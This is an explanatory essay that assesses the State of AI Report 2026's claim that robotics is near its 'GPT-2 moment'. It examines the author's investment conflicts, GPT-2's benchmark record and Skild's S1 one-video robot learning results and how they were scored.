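# Robotics and physical AI in the State of AI Report 2026: is robotics near its "GPT-2 moment"?

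## What does the report say about robotics, and who is saying it?

The investor Nathan Benaich and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, have published the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of artificial intelligence, since 2018. The ninth edition appeared on 8 October 2026. In the essay that launched it, also titled *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) wrote that robotics is "approaching its GPT-2 moment". GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, showed some skill at tasks it hadn't been trained to do, but not reliably. Benaich argues that developers now train robot models on broader data before giving them a job, and that this helps the robots handle unfamiliar tasks. He adds that new models, hardware and ways of collecting data are arriving together.

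The claim is stronger in some places than in others. The heading of that part of the essay, "Robotics' GPT-2 moment and the rise of world models", sounds as if the moment has come. The sentence underneath is more careful, using both "I think" and "approaching". The one-line summary on the report website's robotics page, reproduced in PyTorchKR's Korean guide to the edition, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), keeps "approaching" but drops "I think". "Approaching" is a weaker claim than "reached". It is also harder to prove wrong, since in the essay Benaich gives no date for the moment and names no test that a robot would have to pass. "2.0 moment" is a looser rendering that Benaich does not use in the essay, and it loses the reference to GPT-2, a specific model whose abilities are on record.

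Others have made the same comparison. The technology news site The Information ran a newsletter headlined *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, which opens by conceding that robots still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor, places robotics in a "GPT-2.5 moment" in its *Robotics predictions for 2026*, with a wide gap remaining between the laboratory and real-world use. Air Street had already raised the idea as a question in late 2024, when Air Street Press' *State of AI outtakes 2 embodied AI* reviewed that year's robot models under the heading "Robotics: a GPT moment?"

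The 2026 edition has 244 slides, which the website sorts into nine topics, including robotics. Benaich earned a doctorate in cancer research and computational biology before he began investing in AI companies in 2013. He wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth and has been the sole author since 2023. PyTorchKR warns readers that the report contains a good deal of first-person opinion from an investor, and its guide marks those passages as the author's view. PyTorchKR also notes that the topic pages often state what a number does not measure. One such caveat, which matters for the robot results, is that a partial score is not a rate of completed tasks.

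### Programmed robots and trained robots

Benaich uses "physical AI" for the whole area, including in the subtitle of the newsletter version of his essay, *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026). The term means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. VerWey's *Physical AI* (2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes self-driving cars and "smart spaces" as well as robots. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI part 1* uses "embodied AI" as another name for the same thing.

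To make the other terms easier to follow, suppose a canteen wants a robot arm to pick a dirty mug off a tray and set it upside down in a dishwasher rack.

An engineer can program this conventionally by measuring where the tray and the rack are and writing out a sequence: go to a point above the mug, descend twelve centimetres, close the gripper, lift, turn the wrist over, move to the rack, open. The arm will repeat those movements precisely all day. Arms like this are very useful in factories, where fixtures hold every part in the same place. But nothing in the program represents a mug, so if somebody leaves the tray five centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. Many engineers add a camera and a routine that finds the mug, but a wine glass or two stacked mugs would need another rule, and someone has to anticipate each case.

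A robot's policy is the part of its control system that turns what it senses into its next action. In the programmed arm, the policy is the engineer's sequence. A learned policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the current joint angles, outputs a small movement, and repeats the cycle, often many times a second. Because the network computes each movement from a recent image, moving the tray changes the arm's movement without anyone having to write a rule about trays, though the arm may still fail to find the mug.

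The network's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts them. A common way to train a policy starts with a person steering the arm through the mug job by remote control, perhaps a few hundred times, while a computer records the images and the movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. The training program then changes the weights little by little until the network's output for a recorded image is close to the movement the person made at that instant.

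A policy trained only on mug recordings is likely to be of little use for folding towels. Pre-training is meant to address this. Before choosing a particular job, the developer trains one model on a large and varied set of data, such as recordings of arms opening drawers, stacking boxes and folding laundry, and sometimes video of people using their hands. If what the model learns about gripping and lifting carries over, the canteen needs far fewer demonstrations of its own. A robot foundation model is a pre-trained model meant to control robots across many tasks and sometimes across several kinds of body. The claim about a GPT-2 moment concerns the most ambitious case, where the robot makes some progress on a job that was absent from its training data. For example, the canteen might show it a single video of someone loading a mug, without updating the model's weights.

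The change from the old approach to the new one is still under way, and the two overlap in practice. In 2024, Air Street Press described language models as replacing hand-coded behaviour with commands in ordinary language, and Bank of America Institute writes of a shift from rules to data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that how fast robots advance will depend on the supply of high-quality training data, and on how well developers combine foundation models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Someone has to make the recordings in person, for example of a mug in a kitchen, so a method that needs fewer recordings per job would matter to investors because it would save money on every installation.

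A world model, unlike a policy, predicts what will be observed next from past observations and the action taken. Given the picture of the mug and the movement "close the gripper two centimetres too high", it should generate pictures of the mug tipping over. A developer can train or test a policy on these predictions without damaging real objects. Benaich presents world models as a second way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed per job.

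### The exhibits

Benaich supports the claim in the essay with three products. The first is S1, a robot model from the American company Skild, shown above a chart that, according to its caption, relates performance on unseen tasks to the amount of pre-training data. The other two, which involve world models, are GAIA-4, from the London self-driving company Wayve, and Odyssey-3, from Odyssey, which works in the United States and Britain. The robotics topic page adds a fourth piece of evidence as its headline figure, the distance that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have covered without a driver.

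| Exhibit | Who produced the evidence | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Skild S1 | Skild | A company experiment on unfamiliar tasks, with the company's own scoring measure and a comparison model |
| Wayve GAIA-4 | Wayve | An account of what a driving simulator does; Benaich gives no score for it in the essay |
| Odyssey-3 | Odyssey | Company experiments, including some with robot arms |
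| Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo | An operating record from public roads |

Some of these examples bear on the claim more directly than others. Skild's experiment is the most direct, because it involves a pre-trained model and tasks outside the training data. Odyssey's experiments come close, because Benaich is interested in how few demonstrations the arms needed and whether they could recover from mistakes that no demonstration had covered. GAIA-4 is a place to test an AI driver, so even a perfect GAIA-4 would leave open how capable the driver is. Waymo's mileage shows that one kind of physical AI already works for paying passengers. On its own, though, it is weak evidence that broad pre-training gives machines abilities nobody trained them for, because it could also come from years of engineering on a single task. Air Street Press itself estimated that Waymo took fifteen years and more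 than ten billion dollars to reach that point.

### The author's investments

Right after the GPT-2 sentence, Benaich writes that he sees the change "through my investments in companies like Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey". Two of the essay's three robotics examples come from Wayve and Odyssey. He doesn't name Skild here, but "companies like" suggests the list may not be complete.

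The holdings differ in age and type. Air Street Press wrote in 2024 of Benaich's "personal support" for Wayve in its founding days. Wayve raised its seed money in 2017, two years before Air Street had its first fund. Air Street Capital lists Odyssey ("interactive video") and Sereact ("industrial robotics") among its own investments since 2022. Sereact, based in Stuttgart, makes software for warehouse robot arms. According to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal, Air Street took part in Sereact's funding round of about $110 million, announced in April 2026, less than six months before the essay. Black Forest Labs is best known for image-generation models, and Benaich does not explain in the essay what it contributes to robotics.

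His financial interest also extends beyond these four. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm that represents Air Street, announced in March 2026 that Air Street had closed its third fund with more than $232 million, almost twice the size of the second. The money comes from university endowments, foundations, hospitals and similar backers, and is meant for AI companies in Europe and North America. A firm like this gains when other investors believe a branch of AI is about to take off, because they will then pay more for shares in the companies it already holds.

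The report nevertheless describes itself as independent. In *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the report's website, Benaich explains that no AI vendor or lab sponsors the report. State of AI, the site's "about" page, likewise distinguishes it from "vendor-sponsored reports". This is a real difference from many reports with similar titles, and the investments don't contradict it. But the claim of independence is narrow. Having no sponsors means that Wayve did not pay for its place in the essay, but the author can still profit if Wayve does well. Air Street Capital is open about the link between the report and its investing, and tells prospective founders that the report "informs its long-term investment perspective".

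Benaich discloses his conflicts of interest more clearly in 2026 than he did before. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the previous edition from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. In the 2024 essay, Air Street Press praised "our friends at Sereact" near the top and mentioned the investment only in the closing paragraph. Now he names the companies in the sentence after the claim. But he also offers the investments as a reason to believe him, because an investor sees things from the inside. He may well see more than outsiders do, since investors watch prototypes and talk to customers long before anyone publishes. But readers cannot check what he has seen, so it should add little to their confidence. A few lines later, he describes GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3 without repeating that he has money in the companies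 behind them.

Benaich's investments don't make any of the measurements false. Skild's robots would have scored the same without them, and Odyssey's experiments should be judged by how Odyssey ran them. The larger weakness of the evidence is that in each case the company reporting the results had a product to promote. This is true of Skild and Waymo as well as the two companies Benaich funds, and it would still be true if he sold his shares.

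The conflict does matter in Benaich's choice of examples and his interpretation of them. An author with no stake might still have picked Wayve, a well-known company that had raised more than a billion dollars in a single round by 2024. But two out of three is a high proportion in a field with many laboratories. The essay's robotics passage mentions neither Google DeepMind nor NVIDIA, both of which Air Street Press had discussed in 2024 for their work on foundation models for robots. The phrase "GPT-2 moment" is also an interpretation. It places robotics early on a path that, for language models, led to very large businesses, and someone who has bought shares early has reason to like that picture. Outside review offers some protection. According to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* page, practitioners in industry and research review the report, and Benaich thanks them in the essay.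 However, such reviewers are better placed to catch a wrong number than to change which companies an investor finds exciting.

Benaich publicly grades his forecasts each year, and he counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 he made between 2018 and 2024. His research forecasts did better than average, at 63 per cent, and his investment forecasts did worse, at 38 per cent. One of the misses was about robots, and he has not always been enthusiastic about them. In 2024 Air Street Press was "not entirely convinced" by the market for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, and complained of slick videos and lacklustre performance in real use. The report's website now carries a post-mortem on a failed forecast about investment in humanoids, titled "Why we were wrong about humanoids".

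## What does comparing robots to GPT-2 claim?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, and the model worked by continuing a piece of text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as the first GPT. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected the training text by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up, which gave them slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

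GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from web pages, some of which happen to contain translations, summaries and answers to questions. For example, a writer might quote a French phrase and then give the English. Its developers guessed that a large enough model would learn these tasks without being trained specifically for them, because doing so helps it predict the next word. They tested this by writing the task into the text, without changing the model's weights between tasks. For a summary, they gave GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online often put before a short version, and scored the text it produced next.

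The results were very uneven. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which were trained on more than 127,000 example questions. On Natural Questions, which asks factual questions with no passage to read, it got 4.1 per cent right, while systems that could search documents got 30 to 50 per cent. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged that, for practical purposes, this kind of performance was "still far from use-able".

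They also trained three smaller versions on the same text. On LAMBADA, where the model has to guess the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 46 per cent to 55, 60 and 63 per cent as the models got larger, though each gain was smaller than the last. On Natural Questions, the largest model answered about five times as many questions correctly as the smallest.

OpenAI followed GPT-2 in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA with no examples and 85 with some worked examples in the prompt. Using examples this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. GPT-3 was still not a consumer product. OpenAI needed two more years to develop the techniques that turned it into ChatGPT, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a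 robotics boom* (Lee, 2026).

### Three conditions

Since Benaich names no test, any test is an interpretation. GPT-2's record suggests these conditions for a robot model at the same stage:

1. It has some success on unseen tasks without retraining.
2. Its results improve predictably as the developer adds data or enlarges the model.
3. It still fails too often for general use.

Success at an unseen task is more impressive the more the task differs from the training data. A robot that has picked up thousands of cups will probably manage a new cup. Radford and colleagues searched their training text for passages from the tests and found that overlap had raised the CoQA score by about one point at most. Robot developers need a similar check. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, says that after S1 flipped a pancake, staff searched "millions of hours" of data for any kind of flipping and found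 none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). Success is also more impressive when the robot gets less help, and a written instruction gives it much less to go on than a video of the whole job. Either kind of help is compatible with the GPT-2 comparison, since Radford and colleagues also put example pairs in the prompt when they tested translation.

Showing that improvement is predictable requires measurements at several sizes, preferably on the unseen tasks themselves. Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same text. Robot companies more often keep the model fixed and vary the hours of data, which is a reasonable substitute.

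Unreliability is an odd requirement, because any bad robot meets it, but it sets an upper limit on this stage. If you could trust a robot with whatever it found in any kitchen, robotics would be well past GPT-2. Taken literally, then, the claim is modest, since a robot model could reach this stage and still be useless to a canteen.

The comparison is exciting because a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 turned out to be much better. Nobody knew this in 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* presented further improvement from more data and computing power only as a hypothesis. Saying that robotics is near its GPT-2 moment therefore also hints at a forecast that robotics will improve in a similar way, but a robot could meet all three conditions without that forecast coming true.

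### Other people's dates

Some people, including Skild AI, the company behind Benaich's main example, place robotics later on the language-model timeline than he does. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* says robotics had been "stuck in the BERT era", referring to a 2018 Google language model that needed extra training for each new task. The company groups GPT-2 with the research prototypes and compares S1's abilities to GPT-3's, because S1 can follow an example in its prompt.

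Generalist AI, a competitor, also chose GPT-3 as its comparison. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It mentions that GPT-3 averaged about 45 per cent with one example. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first comes from ten robot tasks and the second from a broad set of language tests. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, says researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories hailed a "GPT-3 moment for robotics". Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Ted Xiao, who used to work on robot models at Google DeepMind, said GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3.

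Lee puts the GPT-3 moment much earlier, in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes a written instruction along with camera images. Google's researchers set a can of Coke on a counter near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she didn't appear in the robot data. This was a striking result, but the robot had learned who Swift is from web data and already had plenty of practice at picking things up. Flipping a pancake for the first time is a harder test of handling unseen tasks.

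Bessemer's "GPT-2.5 moment" falls in between. Levine, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) write in *Bessemer Predicts* that robot models show real ability and that predictable improvement is starting to appear. Together with the gap between laboratory and field, these claims nearly match the three conditions above. OpenAI never released a GPT-2.5, so it's hard to know how the label differs from "GPT-2". The Information uses "GPT-2 era" and describes roboticists as "flush with venture cash" while they work toward a "ChatGPT moment".

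The ChatGPT comparison, by contrast, is about when the public notices and starts using the technology. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said in January 2026 that this moment was "nearly here" for physical AI. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports a similar hope from the Chinese robot maker Unitree. Bessemer Venture Partners, in a write-up of a founder panel it hosted in March, says the moment hasn't happened yet, and Pathak agrees that S1 isn't ready for homes.

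Skild's other co-founder, Abhinav Gupta, doubts that there will be a single moment. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), he argues that it cannot come overnight because people have to put robots into service one by one. He expects robots to appear first in factories and warehouses, then in airports and shopping malls, and finally in homes. He also says that the start of a "GPT moment" is under way and will play out over the next year to year and a half. These statements are consistent if "GPT moment" means robots becoming a common sight. But that measures how widely people use robots, which is weak evidence of whether a model can do an unfamiliar job.

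Much of the disagreement is about which feature of the language models matters. S1 and GEN-1.5 resemble GPT-3 in that a user can show them a task in the prompt, but they are closer to GPT-2 in how often they fail. Many of the people who place robotics at a later point in the GPT timeline sell robot models or have invested in them, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm. Benaich's label is more cautious than Skild's own.

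### Where the comparison may break down

Robots differ from language models in several ways, including installation, as Gupta points out. Copying a language model costs almost nothing, and ChatGPT reached its users through a web page. Levine and colleagues add that a chatbot can serve thousands of people at once from shared chips, whereas a robot needs a new prediction every few milliseconds and so effectively needs its own processor.

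One reply is that the machines are getting cheaper. Mike Winn, who runs the drone software company DroneDeploy, told Bessemer that the price of ground robots for construction sites had fallen from $100,000 to under $15,000 in a few years. Another is that a new model can be built into machines that factories already buy. ABB and Universal Robots, two large makers of robot arms, are building Skild's software into their products. This should speed up adoption, though not to the pace of a website. The objection does little to weaken Benaich's version of the comparison, because hardly anybody could use the full GPT-2 at first either. OpenAI initially withheld it for fear of misuse.

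A second difference is that a robot's mistakes can do lasting damage, such as breaking a wine glass in a canteen. OpenAI said GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and a reader could throw away the bad attempts. Levine and colleagues say real deployment requires 99.9 per cent reliability, and warn that getting there from 80 per cent may require different methods, such as adding a sense of touch. For a canteen that washes 1,000 mugs a day, that improvement would reduce failures from 200 a day to one. Longer jobs are more likely to fail. If a job has twenty steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, the robot will finish without an error only about 82 per cent of the time.

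Developers answer that robots can learn to recover from mistakes. Gupta compares practice in simulation to playing tennis in high wind with a wet ball. Skild and Generalist both describe robots that detected a failed attempt and tried again without having been shown how. Trying again helps if a mug slips, but not if it has already broken. Gupta also recommends that companies start in places where mistakes do little damage and people are nearby. Damaging mistakes don't count against the claim that robotics is near its "GPT-2 moment", because unreliability is part of what the term means. But they make it less likely that widespread use would follow as quickly as it did for language models.

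Another problem is that robots have different bodies. Every computer can handle the same text, but a movement command only makes sense for a particular machine. RT-2's output was a short string of numbers giving the position and angle of a gripper and how far to open it, which would not specify how to position the fingers of a five-fingered hand. If data from one robot were useless for another, each manufacturer would have to collect its own from scratch.

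Skild's answer is to train one model on data from many kinds of robot, in the hope that it learns things about objects and forces that apply to all of them. Generalist AI has some evidence that this can work. In some cases, its robot copied a task after watching a person's bare hands or a demonstration recorded in a simulator, even though its training data contained no simulation. There is less evidence for robots with very different bodies. Pathak told Wessling that Skild hadn't yet had time to scale the model up for humanoids.

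The shortage of data is the most serious objection, because it threatens the predictable improvement that the comparison relies on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that already existed. For RT-2, Lee reports that Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and that its workers then spent 17 months steering them through more than 130,000 demonstrations, or roughly 600 per robot per month. Levine and colleagues estimate that the world has about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data, compared with a billion hours of internet video. They expect the industry to spend more than $3 billion collecting robot data over two years.

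Web text was also varied. Vedder points out in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every new page contained something new, which kept language models from simply memorising their training data. Another hour of data from the same robot arm stacking the same boxes is much less useful for training.

The 300,000-hour estimate may make the shortage look worse than it is. According to Li, Generalist alone had more than 500,000 hours by April 2026, the month Bessemer published its figure. The numbers probably differ because Generalist records people doing tasks by hand, while Bessemer was counting something narrower. If human recordings are good enough, the supply is far larger. Levine and colleagues cite Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and needed only 62 hours of robot data to pick up and place objects successfully 80 per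 cent of the time. Picking and placing is about the simplest thing a robot arm does, so it's unclear how well this approach would work on harder tasks.

Simulation is another source of data. It works well for teaching robots to walk but less well for tasks involving cloth, liquids and other things that change shape. Skild AI rates simulated data as low in diversity, but Skild's Pathak called it very diverse in his interview with Wessling. Robots at work could eventually supply data too. For example, 300 robots running ten hours a day would record about a million hours in a year, although many of those hours would show the same few jobs.

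Robots may also need less data of their own than people assume. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were very good after five rounds. This is a single demonstration by someone who works for the developer, and small errors matter little in painting, but it suggests that robots can get some of the knowledge they need from other kinds of training.

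Even with enough data, robot models may not acquire new abilities the way GPT-2 did. GPT-2 was surprising because its skills appeared as a by-product of predicting words. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, observes that the ability to follow an example in the prompt does not seem to arise naturally in robot models, and that developers often have to train for it. Generalist says it did not train GEN-1.5 for this, which would make that model a closer parallel to GPT-2. Skild did train S1 for it, and its results suggest that this training mattered a great deal. With the same 100,000 hours of data, the version trained to follow a video scored 66 per cent per step on unseen tasks, against 9 per cent for the version that took written instructions.

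## What did Skild's S1 model do on tasks it had not seen?

When Skild announced S1 in August 2026, it published videos of a robot potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks take up to ten minutes and have dozens of steps. Skild says none of them appeared in the training data, and the robot attempted each one after a single video demonstration. The 66 per cent figure that Benaich quotes comes from a separate experiment, in which Skild compared video prompts with written instructions.

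### From a video to a movement

S1's training data came from four sources: people steering robots by remote control, people doing jobs with hand-held grippers or sensor gloves, first-person video, and simulation. Skild mixes them because each has a weakness. Remote control produces recordings that closely match what a robot will do at work, but it is slow. Video of people is plentiful and varied, but human hands don't move like grippers. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar spent collecting data, because bad recordings can make a model worse.

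S1 takes a demonstration as input instead of the written instruction used by a vision-language-action model. In training, it might receive a recording of someone loading a mug and have to predict a robot's movements as it does the same task. The demonstration may come from a different room, camera angle or body, so copying it exactly would fail because the mug may be somewhere else or the gripper may have a different shape. To predict well, the model has to infer the demonstrator's goal, match objects between the two scenes, and track the robot's progress through the task.

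This works only if the training data is varied. If every mug in the data went into a dishwasher, the model could predict the task from the mug alone, without using the demonstration. Once the data also includes people filling mugs, stacking them and hanging them on hooks, the model has to use the demonstration to determine which task to do.

To give the trained model a new job, an operator films someone doing it and puts the video in the prompt. The model combines the video with current images from the robot's cameras and outputs movements for the robot's own body. Its weights don't change, so it retains nothing about the job once the video is removed. This is in-context learning, as with GPT-3. It is also a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because pre-training adjusts the weights until the model can follow demonstrations in general, and the video then supplies the particular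 job.

Skild has promised more detail on the training in later posts. In *Skild AI S1*, a post for the software company eesel, Kira (2026) describes Skild's wider system as two policies working together. A slower one chooses an action, such as picking up a cup, and a faster one converts it into joint angles and motor forces.

Skild also published a timeline for the plant. The soil, pot, watering can and plant arrived at its office at 8:54 in the evening. Staff moved furniture, started filming at 9:16 and had their video by 9:22. The robot started work at 9:27. Mossalgue points out in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that the 11 minutes in Skild's publicity exclude the setup before filming. The robot started work 33 minutes after the delivery, still much less than the hours or days of remote-controlled demonstrations that a new job usually needs.

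Some of the clips suggest that S1 does more than replay what it has watched. In one, the person in the video waters a plant with a watering can, but the robot has only a cup of water and uses that. In another, the person fills a glass with juice, and the robot, whose glass is nearly full, tops it up. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did the same step with a controlled movement. Skild also filmed the robot retrying after failures while assembling a skateboard wheel, another unseen task. Skild chose the clips, so they are evidence that the robot can do these things, but they don't show how often it does.

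### The experiment

Skild trained some models to follow video prompts and others to follow written instructions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data from a filtered part of its collection. Both kinds had the same data and computing power, and the same design except for the component that takes in the prompt. Skild then tested them on two sets of its own tasks, one that was in the training data and one that wasn't. According to Kira, the test tasks took four to eight minutes each, and the robot in the published videos had two arms. Skild doesn't name the robot or say how many trials it ran.

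| Tasks | Hours of training data | Video prompt | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 1,000 | 43% | 53% |
| Seen | 100,000 | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen | 100,000 | 66% | 9% |

The scores for seen tasks at 100,000 hours come from Kira, and Skild states the others in its post. For unseen tasks with less data, Skild provides a chart and describes it only in general terms, saying that scores rose slowly with written instructions and much faster with video prompts.

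When the model was trained on only 1,000 hours of data, written instructions worked better than videos on familiar tasks. Skild says this is because a video contains far more detail than a sentence, so a model with little training can focus on details that don't matter. With more data, the extra detail helps because words are ambiguous. Paxton gives the example of "put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face.

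van Weelie (2026), in *Skild AI launches S1*, concludes that teams with a modest amount of data are right to keep using written instructions. That is a lot to rest on a ten-point gap with no trial count. If Skild scored each model on 100 independent attempts, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the models were equally good. The gap on unseen tasks is a different matter. At 57 points, it would be very hard to explain by chance even with 20 attempts per model.

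In this experiment, a task is "unseen" if the whole task doesn't appear in the training data, though parts of it may. Skild describes flipping a pancake as a new movement, and other unseen tasks as familiar movements combined in a new order. The published score averages over all the unseen tasks, so it could be high because S1 is good at new combinations, even if it often fails at new movements. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show whether this is the case.

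Skild measured the effect of distance from the training data in another way, by changing the scene of one familiar task in stages. The testers moved every object by up to 30 centimetres and turned it by up to 45 degrees, then swapped the objects for others with the same use, and finally arranged the scene so that the robot had to do half of its actions with the opposite arm. In the last arrangement, performance fell up to three times as much for the model given written instructions as for the model given a video.

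In a second version of the test, Skild varied how much the scene differed from the video in the prompt. S1 handled changes in the objects and their positions, and its score fell sharply only when the robot had to switch arms. For the canteen, this suggests that one video could cover a tray in a new position or a different style of mug, but that moving the dishwasher to the robot's other side might require a new video.

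### What 66 per cent measures

Skild describes its score as the average per-step success rate across all tasks. When the robot fails a step, a person fixes the problem so the robot can continue and testers can grade every step. NVIDIA, which supplies Skild's computing technology and has invested in the company, similarly describes the result as a success rate of about 66 per cent per step.

Benaich calls the measure "cumulative" and Mossalgue describes it as an average of cumulative success, but Skild's August post doesn't use that word. The word changes what the number means, because on a cumulative measure a step normally counts only if the robot has also completed all the steps before it.

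Suppose that loading a mug has five steps, and that each works 86.5 per cent of the time once the one before is done. Out of 1,000 attempts, these are the numbers that would get through each step:

| Step | Attempts that complete it |
|---|---|
| Grasp the mug | 865 |
| Lift it off the tray | 748 |
| Turn it over | 647 |
| Lower it into the rack | 560 |
| Let go without tipping it | 484 |

The average of the five numbers is 661, so the robot scores 66 per cent. But only 484 attempts end with a mug in the rack, a completion rate of 48 per cent. In general, if a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the cumulative score is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n and the completion rate is pⁿ. For a job with 30 equally difficult steps, a score of 66 per cent would mean about 42 per cent of attempts are completed.

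Skild's wording suggests a simpler measure, in which 66 per cent is the average chance that the robot completes a step after a person has fixed any earlier failure. This also better explains the human help, which would be unnecessary if every step after a failure counted as failed anyway. On this reading, a robot doing a 30-step job would need help about ten times, or roughly once a minute if the job takes ten minutes.

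The completion rate could then be very low. If each step of the mug job worked 66 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish without help in about 13 per cent of attempts. It would almost never finish a 30-step job. But steps aren't equally hard, and failures may cluster in a few bad attempts, so the true rate could be much higher. On any given task, the completion rate can't exceed the score, because an attempt that finishes without help earns full marks and a failed one may still earn some. Skild hasn't published the completion rate or said whether a step counts as a success when the robot gets it right on a second try.

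The sevenfold advantage over written instructions also depends on the measure, so the ratio alone tells us little about how useful the robot is. In the five-step example with cumulative scoring, a score of 9 per cent corresponds to a 31 per cent chance of success at each step. The better robot would be less than three times as likely to succeed at each step, but more than 160 times as likely to finish the whole job.

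### What the comparison isolates

The two models had the same data, design and computing power, so the gap between them must come from the form of the prompt and from training with that form. This makes the comparison a well-designed test of whether video is a better way to specify a new task. Skild built both models, so the test doesn't compare S1 with the best model from another company.

A video also gives the robot much more information than a written instruction, and Skild doesn't say how detailed its written instructions were. A list of 30 steps, which a language model could write automatically, would have been a stronger baseline than "pot the plant". Such a list might have closed some of the gap between text and video on jobs that combine familiar movements. It would probably have helped less with flipping a pancake, because the motion of a spatula is hard to describe in words.

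S1's score rose as Skild added data, which supports Benaich's claim about broader pre-training, though this evidence comes from a model that learned to use demonstrations. The gap between S1 and the low-scoring model doesn't support the claim, because both had the same amount of pre-training.

Skild also compared a single video with the usual method of teaching a robot a new job. It retrained the model with written instructions on the unseen tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 remote-controlled demonstrations. Skild estimated, from the measurements on either side, that the retrained model matched S1's 66 per cent at about 380 demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86 per cent.

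Collecting 380 demonstrations would take 50 to 100 hours, according to NVIDIA, or about 8 to 16 minutes each. At that pace, 2,000 would take roughly 260 to 530 hours. So a video saves a lot of work at the start, but a customer who needs a better result than S1's would still have to collect demonstrations. Skild expects the difference to shrink as it scales up pre-training further. Skild reports no results for retraining S1 on extra demonstrations, which might work better than either method alone. Mossalgue suggests a similar combination, in which a team shows the robot one video, tests it, and collects more data for the parts that go wrong.

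Skild considers this saving the main purpose of pre-training, and perhaps the only one. It cites research co-written by Pathak in which policies trained from scratch, given enough task data, matched the peak performance of a retrained foundation model. If that holds generally, pre-training is most valuable to customers who can't collect that much data.

### Outside checks, speed and customers' sites

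Nobody outside Skild can repeat the experiment yet. As van Weelie notes, Skild hasn't released the model, the test tasks or a technical paper, and it has given no error bars. It is letting a limited group of industrial partners use S1 and plans to widen access.

Paxton points to independent work by Edward Johns and colleagues, published in *Science Robotics*, in which robots learned a thousand tasks in a day from one demonstration per task. This makes it more plausible that a robot can learn from a single example, but it doesn't test Skild's score or its ten-minute jobs.

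On the choice of tasks, Pathak told Wessling that the company kept answering questions on social media with new tasks. That is a better answer than repeating the original four demonstrations, but to judge it, an outsider would need to know how many requests Skild tried and how many failed.

Skild gives no speeds for S1. Filming the plant demonstration took at most six minutes, but Skild doesn't say how long the robot then took to pot the plant. In a separate post, Skild acknowledges that speed matters, describing a factory line with ten stations, five of them run by robots, where one slow station holds up the whole line. It also recalls that teaching a model to cook eggs took a week for the first egg and then two months to work reliably with different eggs and setups. Skild concludes that "seeing is not believing in robotics", which is a good reason to treat its own pancake video with caution.

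Skild hasn't yet scaled S1 up for humanoids, so it is also unclear how well the model would work on them. A humanoid did adapt after damage to its limbs in an earlier result, but it was running a previous version of the model. Gupta told The Next Web that humanoid hardware isn't ready for deployment.

A month after announcing S1, Skild showed a humanoid playing football. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy learned by playing against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years before Skild transferred it to a real robot. This separate stage of training changed the policy's weights, so the demonstration doesn't show that a humanoid could learn a job from one video.

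For customers, the most important evidence would be completion rates from their own sites. Skild said in August that S1 was already in use with commercial partners, and Pathak promised to show it in production within weeks. In September, NVIDIA described a two-armed robot running Skild's software that helps the manufacturer Foxconn assemble NVIDIA computer systems. It installs two parts, fastens 16 screws and adapts when something disturbs the work. This is a demanding factory job, but NVIDIA doesn't say how often the robot finishes it or needs help.

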